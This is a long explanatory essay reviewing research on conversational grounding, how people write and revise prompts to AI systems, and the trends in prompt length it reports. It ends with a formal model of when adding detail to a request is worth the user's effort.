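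In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded conversations, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and then she answers no. In their account, Alan has not really asked the question until Barbara shows that she has understood it. Every contribution has a presentation phase, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of understanding. The speaker and listener move on once they both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

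A nod or a fitting reply is evidence that the listener has understood. A reply that doesn't fit exposes a misunderstanding, as when Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where to meet him.

Older theories held that a speaker should make each utterance brief and complete. Clark and Brennan object that speakers often can't, because they are short of time, make mistakes or know too little about the listener. It may take less work overall to say something rough and let the listener help to fix it. According to their principle of least collaborative effort, people try to minimise the total work that speaker and listener do, not just the speaker's share.

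In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied eight pairs of students. A screen separated the partners, who had identical sets of 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order, and each pair did this six times. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the last. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "The ice skater."

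The matchers helped by asking for more description when they needed it. They did so for 36% of the figures in the first round but only 3% by the sixth. The short descriptions at the end worked because of the longer exchanges at the start, and would have meant little to a newcomer. A user who opens a new chat with "Write a toast for Taylor" is making a similarly short request, but the model has had no earlier exchanges to help it understand what the user wants.

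Speakers may be less considerate than this. Davies (2006) coded dialogues for the effort in each utterance and found more support for a principle of least individual effort, in which speakers mainly minimize their own effort. If Davies is right, people also give short first requests to human listeners, and these succeed because the listener fills in what is missing.

The medium affects how much of each kind of effort people need to make. In a typed chat, as in a letter, users can revise a message before sending it and reread it later, but the listener can't see a puzzled face or hear a doubtful tone. Clark and Brennan observe that when handing over the turn takes a lot of time or effort, people try to do more within each turn. A rough first prompt may therefore be a sensible choice with a chatbot that answers in seconds, but less so with an agent that works for hours.

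### What is missing when the listener is a model

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this shared work models do. The researchers used an LLM to label each turn in logs of people chatting with OpenAI models and in conversations where a human played the assistant. Users sought to clarify something in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. The paper bases its headline claim, that models clarify a third as often as people, on these figures.

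That comparison needs care because the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, about as often as the models did. The difference was in how much the users had to clarify. The tasks in the two sets of conversations also differed.

The other results show a clearer difference between models and human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long answer may happen to include what the user wanted, but the user still has to find it.

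The models also produced many acknowledgements, which Shaikh and colleagues think made users wrongly feel understood. Between people, "I see" is evidence of understanding, though not always good evidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes feeling understood from receiving a correct answer, and warns that users who feel understood may check the answer less. The logs come from older models, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

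Even after working together for a while, a person and a model don't reliably develop the shorthand that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs saw. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved a series of four puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the other had to build it from a set of 24. The same pieces recurred, so each pair could settle on names for them. Accuracy did not improve significantly from one puzzle to the next, although a study of this size could miss a modest gain. Pairs did better when the partner giving instructions could see the other's work and so had evidence of understanding that did not depend on words.

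Models can develop conventions, but apparently not the ones that people find natural. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants spent 50 rounds describing and identifying abstract figures with a partner, without knowing whether the partner was a person or GPT-5. According to the summary in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording. Mixed pairs did poorly, even when the model was told to write more concise, humanlike descriptions. Partners could see whether each choice was right but could not discuss the descriptions, so the result doesn't show how much a conversation might have helped.

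Users sometimes put less effort into explaining what they want to an AI than to a person. In the small comparison in *Beyond Prompts*, which used tasks such as choosing gifts and learning web development, users told human assistants what was wrong with a suggestion and why, interrupted to ask about things they didn't follow, and volunteered background. With GPT-4, they tended to ignore the parts of a list they disliked and continue from the parts they liked. This gave GPT-4 less information, because choosing an option conveys less than explaining why the others are wrong.

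*Beyond Prompts* offers two explanations for the difference. Speech makes short reactions easy, and an assistant who asks questions gets the user to talk more. People's expectations may matter too. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

### When the intention is not yet formed

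Common ground helps a listener work out what a speaker means, but sometimes the speaker doesn't yet mean anything definite. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), the library scholar Robert S. Taylor described four stages in a person's need for information. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to express. The conscious need is a rambling mental description, and the formalised need is a clear statement of it. The compromised need is the question the person puts to the library, adjusted to what they expect the library to provide.

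Someone writing a toast might start with a feeling that the guest of honour deserves better than the usual speech. That feeling becomes an idea, "something about how long we've known each other, but not soppy", and then a plan for a five-minute speech built around one story. The person may still type "Write a toast for Taylor", because that seems like the kind of thing one asks a chatbot for. Robert Taylor thought that a good librarian talks with the enquirer to work back from the question to the need behind it.

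Nicholas Belkin, Robert Oddy and Helen Brooks took the argument further in *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982). ASK stands for "anomalous state of knowledge", in which a person notices a gap in their knowledge but can't say exactly what would fill it, because that would require the knowledge they lack. They concluded that a retrieval system should invite people to describe their problem rather than demand a precise request. By the same reasoning, a user who is stuck might do better to tell a model about the friendship, the party and their worry about sounding soppy than to try to specify the speech.

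Both accounts concern searches for documents that already exist, where the searcher mainly lacks knowledge about the world. Someone who asks AI to write a toast may also not know what they want, so a complete specification may not exist before they see a draft.

Research on writing suggests that people often don't have a complete intention before they start. Subramonyam and colleagues draw on a model by John Hayes and Linda Flower in which writers plan, put ideas into words and review the result in repeated, overlapping cycles, so the plan changes as the text grows. They also describe a study of artists making still-life drawings. Artists who handled and rearranged the objects before and while settling on a composition produced work that experts rated as more original and of higher quality. The study doesn't prove that exploring improves the work, since more talented artists may explore more.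 But it fits the idea that people form an intention partly by handling the material.

A user who wants a toast already knows some of the details, such as the occasion and the length, and can include them in a longer prompt. But the user cannot describe a theme they have not yet chosen, and would have to guess if asked for a more thorough prompt at that point.

Showing the user a draft helps, but it also influences what they want. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people tend to fixate on the first solution they see and refine it instead of looking for a different one, and they suspect that people with the least developed intentions do this most. Someone who would never have thought of golf jokes may spend ten minutes improving the ones in the first draft of a toast. The finished toast may match what the user wants partly because the draft changed what they wanted. A satisfaction rating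 taken at that point cannot show how much of the match is due to this change, which is a problem for any study that measures intent alignment by asking users whether they got what they meant.

### How people without AI expertise write prompts

The best-known study of how non-experts write prompts is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues. They gave ten people without AI expertise a tool for designing a GPT-3 chatbot and watched them try to improve the chatbot by changing its prompt. The participants tried ideas as they occurred to them instead of testing systematically, and they drew broad conclusions from very few examples. They also wrote instructions much as they would for a person, but the model did not respond as they expected.

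Some of this is out of date. GPT-3 was far weaker at following instructions than current models, and talking to a model as one would to a colleague is probably a much better strategy today. The participants were also writing a prompt that had to work across many later conversations. Yang and colleagues calculated that rare failures can stay hidden for dozens of outputs, so the habit of judging from one output is a serious problem when writing such a prompt. It is less of a problem for someone who needs only one toast and can read it before using it.

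Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still write that users "consistently struggle" with prompts and fail to include the appropriate level of detail. They cite *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* for this, so their survey shows that researchers still consider the problem open, but not that anyone has repeated the result with newer models. That study's experiments would be worth repeating, ideally with people making something for themselves.

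### Who finds it hardest

People also differ in how easily they can put things into words. Nielsen (2023), in *The Articulation Barrier*, argues that prompts favour people who write well, and that researchers and journalists overlook this because they write for a living. Nielsen estimates that about half the population of rich countries is not articulate enough in writing to use ChatGPT well, and expects that fewer than 20% are articulate enough for advanced use, with 10% as the best guess.

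Nielsen based these estimates on reading skills, having found no large international studies of writing. The data came from an international survey of adult skills conducted between 2012 and 2017. Nielsen counted everyone below Level 3 on the survey's literacy scale as a low-literacy reader and assumed that writing is harder than reading.

The next round of the survey supports the count. In *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that 26% of adults scored at Level 1 or below and 31% at Level 2, so about 57% fell below Nielsen's line. In the United States, the share at Level 1 or below rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), a release from the National Center for Education Statistics.

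Some people below the line may still be able to write good prompts. The OECD describes adults at Level 2 as able to find information in longer texts, paraphrase it and consider more than one criterion when choosing or producing a response, which sounds like enough to ask for a five-minute retirement toast with a golf joke. Adults at Level 1 can understand short texts but may struggle to check a long answer, and those below Level 1, about 9% of adults, work mainly with single sentences. The survey gives good reason to expect some people to prompt more successfully than others, but it can't support a figure as precise as 10%, because nobody in it wrote a prompt.

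The figures for immigrants need similar caution. Foreign-born adults with foreign-born parents scored 44 points lower in literacy than native-born adults with native-born parents, nearly a whole proficiency level. The OECD attributes much of that gap to other differences between the groups. The survey also tests people in the languages of the country where they live, but users can often write to a model in their first language. Someone who has to write in a second language, perhaps because the guests will hear the toast in English, may know exactly what tone they want but not the word for it. This is another example of the instruction gap, and a low reading score is only indirect evidence of how often it occurs.

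Culture, like language, is a source of inequality. Ziems and colleagues point out that developers train models mostly on data from Western, educated and rich societies, so models tend to reproduce those societies' customs and styles of communication. A user whose colleagues would find it disrespectful to joke about an elder who is retiring may need to tell the model so, while a user in California gets a suitable tone by default. The first user would then have more to specify even if both wrote equally well.

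The case for plain language is that the alternatives are hard too. To use menus, people must learn where commands are and what they do, and to write code, they must learn a grammar in which small mistakes cause errors. On the survey's test of adaptive problem solving, which covers working out and adjusting the steps towards a goal, 29% of adults scored at Level 1 or below, slightly more than in literacy. This gives a rough idea of how many people might find menus and code difficult. A person who writes awkward sentences may still find it easier to ask for a picture of a cowboy on an airless planet than to make one with hundreds of Photoshop commands.

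Nielsen concedes part of this: skilled users can get a result much faster by describing it than by issuing commands. The objection is that menus show people what they can do, while an empty text box requires them to think of it. Plain language probably is easier for most people when the request is simple and uses everyday words. The advantage is less certain when the user needs several rounds of precise description or doesn't know which choices exist. Literacy scores can't show when plain language is easier than menus. That would take an experiment in which people with a wide range of reading and writing skills make the same things by prompt and by menu.

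## How much do people specify in practice, and what do they do after a miss?

Most people start with a fairly loose request and settle the details after seeing an answer. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample includes free and paying users but excludes Anthropic's agents, such as Claude Code.

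A model rated how specific each user's wording was on a scale from 1 (vague, high-level goals) to 6 (precise language with explicit criteria for success). The average was 2.74 and the most common score was 2, which means a general direction and some context but little precision. "Write a toast for Taylor" would probably score 1, and the version with the retirement party, the five minutes and the golf might score 4. In 41% of conversations, users asked for everything at once and made no attempt to break the work into steps.

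These scores do not show that people prompt badly. In about a third of the conversations, the user had no task with clear stakes and was chatting, exploring an idea or asking a simple question. Someone asking for the capital of Peru, for example, doesn't need to give success criteria. Models also meet many unstated requirements, as Yang and colleagues found.

Shao and colleagues sorted the remaining tasks into four levels by how easily someone could undo a mistake, who would see it and how much harm it could do. Private notes are at the lowest level and regulatory filings at the highest. The average specificity score was 1.21 times as high at the highest level as at the lowest, while the average conversation was 1.91 times as long (12.4 turns, compared with 6.5).

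A ratio of ratings is hard to interpret, but the rise in specificity looks modest. If the lowest-stakes tasks averaged 2.5, the highest-stakes ones would average about 3.0, which on this scale still means key constraints are missing.

The extra turns probably include a good deal of revision, but a contract also has more parts to discuss than a private note. In 21% of the highest-stakes conversations, users engaged with the output mainly by asking for explanations or further detail, compared with 11% one level below. The share who accepted the output as it was fell from 21% at the lowest stakes level to 13% at the highest.

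People left more to the model when mistakes were easy to spot and fix. The model worked alone or with minimal user input in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides, compared with 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

Users often add detail during a conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from January 2026, all with several exchanges. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier answers to refine the result. According to Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, users clarified their goal in about half of the conversations and gave examples of good output in about 41%. Both were more than 20 percentage points more common in conversations where users refined the result than in those where they didn't.

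Harder tasks could explain why these habits go together. The sample excludes conversations that ended after one answer, so we can't use the 85.7% to estimate how often a first answer is good enough.

Users also specified more when a conversation produced an artefact, such as a document or an app. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, 14.5 points more likely to specify a format and 13.4 points more likely to give examples. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic suggests that polished work may discourage questions, or that people may check it somewhere else.

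### What goes wrong, and how users recover

Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations. They define it broadly as anything that slows or blocks the user's progress, including wrong answers, misunderstandings and rounds of clarification. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user left something out and the model misread the request, and each problem made the other worse. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6%, mostly because it could not do what the user asked, and the user alone caused it in 19.4%, nearly always by making a vague request.

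Together, these figures imply that an underspecified request contributed to about 61% of the conversations with friction, or about 30% of all conversations. The true share could be higher, because users who didn't notice a wrong default, or who gave up without complaint, may have left no sign of friction. It could be lower, because the model that classified the conversations could see how each one turned out. A request can look vague once the user has corrected the answer, even if most readers would have found it clear at the time.

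The study's main weakness is that it relies on a model to classify conversations, so its percentages are rough estimates. For each category, Shao and colleagues compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until the two sets agreed completely. This is weak evidence that the instructions work on new conversations, because the researchers tested them on the same examples they used to refine them. They also could not check the labels on the Claude.ai chats, because Anthropic grouped and summarised those chats to protect privacy and the researchers had no access to the chats themselves.

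When something went wrong, users most often corrected it directly, for instance by pointing out an error or supplying missing text. They did this in 49.7% of the conversations with friction (coincidentally the same figure as for friction itself). In 22.3% they reworded the request instead. When users made direct corrections, the friction led to clarification, learning or a better result in 61.8% of conversations.

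Rewording ended in confusion or wasted effort more often than users' other responses did. This happened in 19.8% of cases when users changed the language of the request, and in 40.4% when they tried again after the system removed an image.

A correction usually contains information that the model did not have. If the model has drafted a wedding speech, "Taylor is retiring, not getting married" supplies the missing fact, whereas rephrasing the request as "Please write some words in Taylor's honour" still leaves it out. Asking a question can also help, because the answer may show the user where the misunderstanding is. Conversations in which users checked for a misunderstanding had the highest rate of productive outcomes, at 67.1%.

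But the comparison does not prove that people who reword would do better to correct. Users can correct an answer only if they can tell what is wrong with it, and such answers are probably easier to fix. People may reword because they have no idea what went wrong, or because the model has refused, and then there may be no wording that works. A conversation also counts as "productive" if it made progress, even if the user did not end up with what they wanted.

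Some friction may be useful. It was common and often productive in work such as debugging software and developing a brand's identity, where a draft can help people work out what they want.

Users of coding agents often correct them as well. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions raises the figure to 50.2%. Both figures are shares of prompts, so they are not comparable with the share of whole conversations in which Shao and colleagues found friction.

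A model also sorted the sessions by user behavior. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the agent in detail. Users changed their goals in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the rest. Most corrections therefore seem to come from users whose overall goal stayed the same, although they may have noticed some requirements only when they saw the code.

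The sessions mostly went well despite all the corrections, and the model scored 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. Half of Claude Code's turns took about 20 seconds or less, so it was practical for developers to look at the result and then say what was wrong with it. These developers were early adopters, and other users may be less willing or able to correct an agent so closely.

### Writing for a more capable model

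Logs can't easily show whether a better model leads people to write more, because users and their tasks change at the same time as the model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) separated these influences with an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis plan they published in advance.

In December 2023, 1,893 people each saw a target picture and tried to reproduce it by prompting an image generator. They had up to 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, to its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or to a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 first rewrote every prompt. Participants did not know which system they had, or that their prompts might be rewritten.

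To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their computer-measured similarity to the target. People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of the standard deviation in scores.

The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap widened with more attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the words in both groups, so the additional text was probably description rather than padding. DALL-E 3 users were also more likely to refine an earlier prompt.

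To find out how much the changed prompts contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. Write Q(m, p) for the average similarity when DALL-E m runs the prompts that users of DALL-E p wrote. The total gain then splits into two parts:

Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

Giving the old prompts to the new model produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. Prompts written for the new model added another 0.0079, or slightly less than half.

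The split looks different if the prompts change first and the model second. On DALL-E 2, the prompts of DALL-E 3 users scored only 0.0020 higher than those of DALL-E 2 users, which could easily be chance (p = 0.56). In this order, the changed prompts contribute about an eighth of the total gain, and the model contributes the rest. The result therefore doesn't mean that better prompting alone is worth half a model upgrade, since the changed prompts improved the images only when people also had DALL-E 3.

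GPT-4's automatic rewriting of users' prompts removed 58% of the benefit of using DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without access to the picture the user was trying to copy, and it often added details the user had not asked for or slightly changed the meaning. The rewriting may also have made it harder for users to learn from mistakes, because they couldn't tell whether a change in the image came from their own words or from GPT-4's. Someone who just wanted an attractive picture might have welcomed the additions.

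The image models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. Each prompt in the experiment also started a new image from scratch, so users who wanted to change one detail had to describe the whole picture again. Many current systems keep the previous image and accept a short correction.

The task was also unusual because participants had to describe a picture they could see, whereas most people asking for an image have to decide what it should look like as well. Jahani and colleagues did not test which changes to the prompts helped, so the experiment does not show that length itself improved the images.

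It does show that people can adapt to a model without being trained or even knowing its name. The lowest-scoring participants gained the most from the better model itself, while the gain from changing prompts did not differ detectably between lower and higher scorers.

### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

Participants in the image experiment could see within minutes whether more detail helped, but people who hand over a long project have to predict what the recipient will need. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from one company each planned a project lasting several months. They spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a new colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, in varying order. All had experience with research agents or coding assistants.

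The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, while those for the colleague averaged 175. Both set out the project's purpose, goals and milestones. Participants added three main kinds of detail to the AI briefs: exact descriptions of the output, lists of sources to use, and points at which the AI had to stop and report. One researcher wanted a score from 0 to 100 for the novelty of a research idea. A designer planning a home renovation named the city departments and the kinds of social media posts that the AI should consult.

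Participants wrote shorter briefs for the colleague than for the AI, but put more effort into making the project sound worthwhile. Some also asked questions, such as whether the colleague would be interested in a particular part of it. The "compass" of the title refers to giving colleagues a direction and letting them find the route, and the "railway tracks" are the step-by-step instructions participants wrote for the AI.

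In interviews, participants explained these differences through four beliefs about AI and people.

| What participants believed about AI | What they believed about a colleague | What they added for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the letter of an instruction and misses the purpose | Works out requirements that nobody has stated | Detailed steps and criteria for judging the result |
| It carries on when it ought to stop | Manages their own progress if the project motivates them | Compulsory check-ins and rules for handling uncertainty |
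| It has broad knowledge but may apply the wrong parts of it | Already has the right expertise | Approved sources, methods and styles of writing |
| It can read almost any amount | Has little time and attention to spare | Large amounts of background material |

One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was hard to maintain. The engineer thought a colleague would realise that a small project needed something simpler.

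The last belief in the table concerns courtesy rather than misunderstanding. Participants trimmed the colleague's brief partly because reading takes time and a long list of instructions can seem insulting, but they saw no need to spare the AI. Some of the 171 extra words therefore reflect this difference in courtesy, rather than an effort to make up for an AI's poor judgement.

No AI or colleague carried out any of the projects, so the study shows what experienced users think an AI needs, but not whether 175 words would have worked just as well. The users' caution about limits has some support, since the agents that Huang and colleagues tested rarely stayed within limits that the request left out. But longer briefs also have risks, because models tend to drop requirements as the list grows.

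The participants had in mind models such as Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, so their expectations may already be out of date. They also worked for a large technology company, where employees seldom see the cost of running an AI. People who pay for their own usage may give the AI less background material.

*Beyond Prompts* seems to suggest the opposite, because its participants explained less to GPT-4 than to a human assistant. But those assistants could ask questions during the task, which isn't possible with a written brief.

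### Are prompts getting longer?

Models receive much more text than they used to, but there is little evidence that the typical person is typing more. A single request can contain the user's latest message, pasted text, attached files, the earlier conversation, standing instructions from a company or user, and the results of an agent's previous steps. Prompt lengths in logs often include all of this.

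The largest reported rise in prompt length comes from *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. The average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025. Programming drove the increase. Requests involving code often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed fairly constant in length.

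Much of a 20,000-token request for a bug fix is likely to be code, files and earlier exchanges, since few people type that much. An ordinary conversation can also produce a large count if the service sends the whole history with each new message. If a user types 20 words at a time and the model replies with 500 each time, the tenth request contains 4,700 words, of which the user typed only 200.

Counts of what users themselves send are much lower. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of real conversations with LLMs, the median user message had 13 tokens, while the model's typical reply had about 561. User messages stayed roughly the same length as conversations went on, so people did not generally respond to earlier answers by writing more.

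A short prompt may depend on a long specification that somebody wrote earlier. *Codified Context* (2026) describes 283 sessions on a software project whose agents loaded background information from prepared files. More than 80% of the 2,801 human prompts had 100 words or fewer, and the agents took another 16,522 turns on their own. Somebody still had to maintain the files, and 4.3% of the substantive prompts went towards building them.

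Studies of prompts over time differ on the direction of change. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action, such as "translate" or "summarise", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%.

Part of this decline came from follow-up messages, which can rely on the earlier conversation. But the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Sentence fragments rose from about 4% to 9% of all requests and questions in the sample, and pasted material with no instruction rose from about 4% to 8%.

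Šekrst and Karlić found that people name the task less often in their prompts, and they think users have learnt to rely on the model to work out what they want done. This is plausible, but the study doesn't show that people say less about the result they want. A prompt can omit the action and still describe the result in detail. "Taylor's retirement toast, five minutes, one golf joke, nothing about the divorce" has no instruction to write anything, yet it specifies far more than "Write a toast for Taylor."

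*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes the opposite trend. Later prompts tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit instructions about format, while earlier ones were more casual and exploratory. This comes from a reading of only 30 pairs of prompts, chosen to represent differences between groups of users as well as changes over time, so it is weak evidence for a general trend.

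Both trends could be real if skilled users are writing fuller specifications while casual users write less. Šekrst and Karlić aimed to study users without technical training, but in a preliminary sample from an online community where people discuss ChatGPT and exchange prompting techniques, they found changes in the opposite direction.

Changes in who uses a service can also look like changes in how people write. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, along with a daily sample of conversations from all users. Between April and September 2024, users' average sentence length increased by about half across the service. Among individual users, it increased by only 6% to 10% over the time they used Copilot.

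Most of the increase came from new users, who wrote differently from earlier users from the start. People who went on to become frequent Copilot users also wrote more complex messages, even in their first conversations. The logs are from 2024 and cover a single service, but they suggest that a rising average doesn't necessarily mean users are learning, since the average can rise as new users join even if hardly anyone changes how they write.

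These habits persisted, whereas people in the image experiment adapted within 25 minutes. Those participants had a target to copy, a cash prize and ten or more chances to try again. Someone who uses a chatbot for occasional questions, by contrast, gets little evidence that a longer request would have brought a better answer, and may have no reason to experiment.

### Why people write more

People may write more because they have just seen a miss, because they expect the model to misread them, because a mistake would be serious, because nobody will be watching the work, or because the model can use more detail. These reasons can overlap, but improvements in AI affect them differently.

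After a miss, users know at least something about what the model lacked, so they can write additions that address it. Better defaults would make these additions less necessary. When users add words in advance to prevent a misreading, they rely on their beliefs about the model, which may be out of date. Someone who always sends a page of precautions never finds out whether a paragraph would have been enough.

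High stakes can justify more detailed instructions even when a model rarely makes mistakes. A person may accept a small risk of a clumsy joke in a private message but not the same risk of a wrong date in a contract. Unattended work can also justify more detail, because the user can't step in after the first mistake. More reliable agents could reduce the need for precautions on a given task, but they also encourage people to hand over longer tasks.

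A more capable model can make extra detail more useful, as DALL-E 3 did. Jahani and colleagues propose a formal model that weighs this kind of benefit against the effort of writing. Progress in AI could therefore shorten some prompts and lengthen others. One person may write 300 words about Taylor because the model's last toast was terrible, and another because the model can now fit six anecdotes into five minutes. Only the first would be relieved to write less, but their prompts would look the same in a log of word counts.

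## How much detail is worth its cost to the user?

Each detail a user adds to a request takes some time and thought, and may bring the output closer to what they want. At some point, adding another detail isn't worth the effort. Two formal models describe where that point lies. Both leave out most of what happens in a real conversation, but we can use them to calculate which users should explain a lot, which should say nothing, and whether people should write more as AI improves.

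### A user's taste and the AI's guess

In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) represent what a user wants as a single number, θ (theta). For Taylor's toast, θ could be how funny the speech should be. Across the population, θ follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It reflects taste rather than quality, since the user and the AI can both write a competent toast.

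Before receiving a prompt, the AI has a prior, a set of probabilities for what a user might want. In the basic version of the model, the prior exactly matches the population's real tastes. With no other information, the AI's best guess is the mean, so that is the default.

The user then sends a message m, which equals θ plus random noise. The user chooses v, the variance of the noise, by deciding how much effort to put in. A hurried "make it quite funny" has a large v, and a careful description with two sample jokes has a small one. The message stands for the whole exchange, including follow-up turns and edits. The AI combines it with the default:

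output = wμ + (1 − w)m, where w = v / (σ² + v)

Here w is the weight the AI puts on its default. Castro and colleagues assume that the AI can tell how noisy a message is, for instance from its length and the number of examples in it. A vague request therefore gets an output close to the default, and a precise one gets an output close to what the user asked for.

If μ is 0 and σ is 1, θ is the number of standard deviations between the user's taste and the average. The fidelity error, the average squared distance between the output and θ, is then w²θ² + w(1 − w). The first term comes from the pull towards the default, and the second comes from noise in the message that reaches the output.

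The communication cost is the information conveyed, −½ ln w, multiplied by λ (lambda), the cost per unit of information. The information conveyed is how far the message narrows down the user's taste compared with knowing only what the population likes. It can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Each extra half bit halves w. An exact description would need w to reach zero, which would take infinitely many bits, so a user can get a perfect match from the AI only by chance.

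Castro and colleagues interpret λ as the smallest improvement in fidelity that is worth a unit of effort. It is low when the AI is easy to instruct or the user cares a lot about the result. Anyone can also do the job without AI, at a fixed cost Γ and with no fidelity error.

### Who says nothing, who explains and who works alone

Castro and colleagues illustrate the model with λ at 1 and Γ at 1.4. A user who works with the AI chooses w to minimise

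w²θ² + w(1 − w) − ½ ln w

For someone who says nothing, w is 1. A slight hint would lower w a little, reducing the error by 2θ² − 1 per unit of w and raising the communication cost by ½ per unit. The hint is worthwhile only if 2θ² − 1 exceeds ½, which means that θ must be more than about 0.87 from the mean. On a bell curve, about 61% of people are closer than that, and their best choice is to accept the default.

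The "−1" accounts for the noise that a vague hint adds. Someone half a standard deviation from the mean would get a worse match by giving a slight hint than by giving none, even if the hint took no effort.

Beyond 0.87, the best weight is w = 1 / (1 + √(4θ² − 3)), which gives these rounded results:

| Distance of taste from the mean | Bits sent | Average output | Fidelity error | Communication cost | Total loss |
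|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.55 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 5 | works alone | 5 | 0 | – | 1.40 |

The total loss rises steadily with distance, so people with unusual tastes are always at least as badly off as everyone else. The fidelity error, however, peaks at 0.75 at the edge of the silent group and then falls. Someone at 0.86, who likes toasts slightly funnier than average, finds the default just good enough to keep. Their speech fits them worse than a slapstick lover's does, because the slapstick lover can't use the default and has to explain what they want.

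With these numbers, working alone is the better choice only beyond about 4.05 standard deviations from the mean, or for roughly one person in 20,000. That share depends heavily on Γ, the effort of working alone, and would rise to about 15% if Γ were 1 instead of 1.4. So someone who can write a toast in ten minutes may be right to ignore the AI, while someone who would need a whole evening should probably explain what they want.

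Making communication easier lowers the specification burden for some users and raises it for others. Suppose λ halves to 0.5. Someone at 2 sends about 30% more information, but their communication cost still falls from 0.76 to 0.50. Someone at 0.8, who used to say nothing, now sends about 0.8 bits, so their communication cost rises from zero to 0.28. They are still better off, because their fidelity error falls by more, from 0.64 to 0.29. A study that measured only effort would count the new tool as a burden for this person. The share of users who say nothing falls only from 61% to about 55%.

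### Why outputs become more alike

In the worked case, 61% of people end up with exactly the same toast, although hardly any two share the same taste. Most of the others get something between their own taste and the average. The outputs have a variance of about 0.53, compared with 1 for the tastes. Each person has correctly weighed a small loss of fidelity against the trouble of explaining, but these losses all move the outputs towards the default.

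Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs always vary less than tastes, and that they vary even less as communicating with the AI takes more effort. When people can opt out and the effort is very high, those with unusual tastes work alone, which restores some variety.

If the AI's prior is too narrow, it treats unusual tastes as rarer than they are, and nearly all of the harm falls on people with those tastes. People near the average gain very little, since most of them were accepting the default anyway. The defaults of real models are often narrow, as Hou and Tang showed with their puzzles. When everyone uses the AI, a prior somewhat wider than the population can even give users a lower average loss than an accurate one. Castro and colleagues prove this for cases where communicating preferences takes a lot of effort, and find it in numerical examples where it takes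 less.

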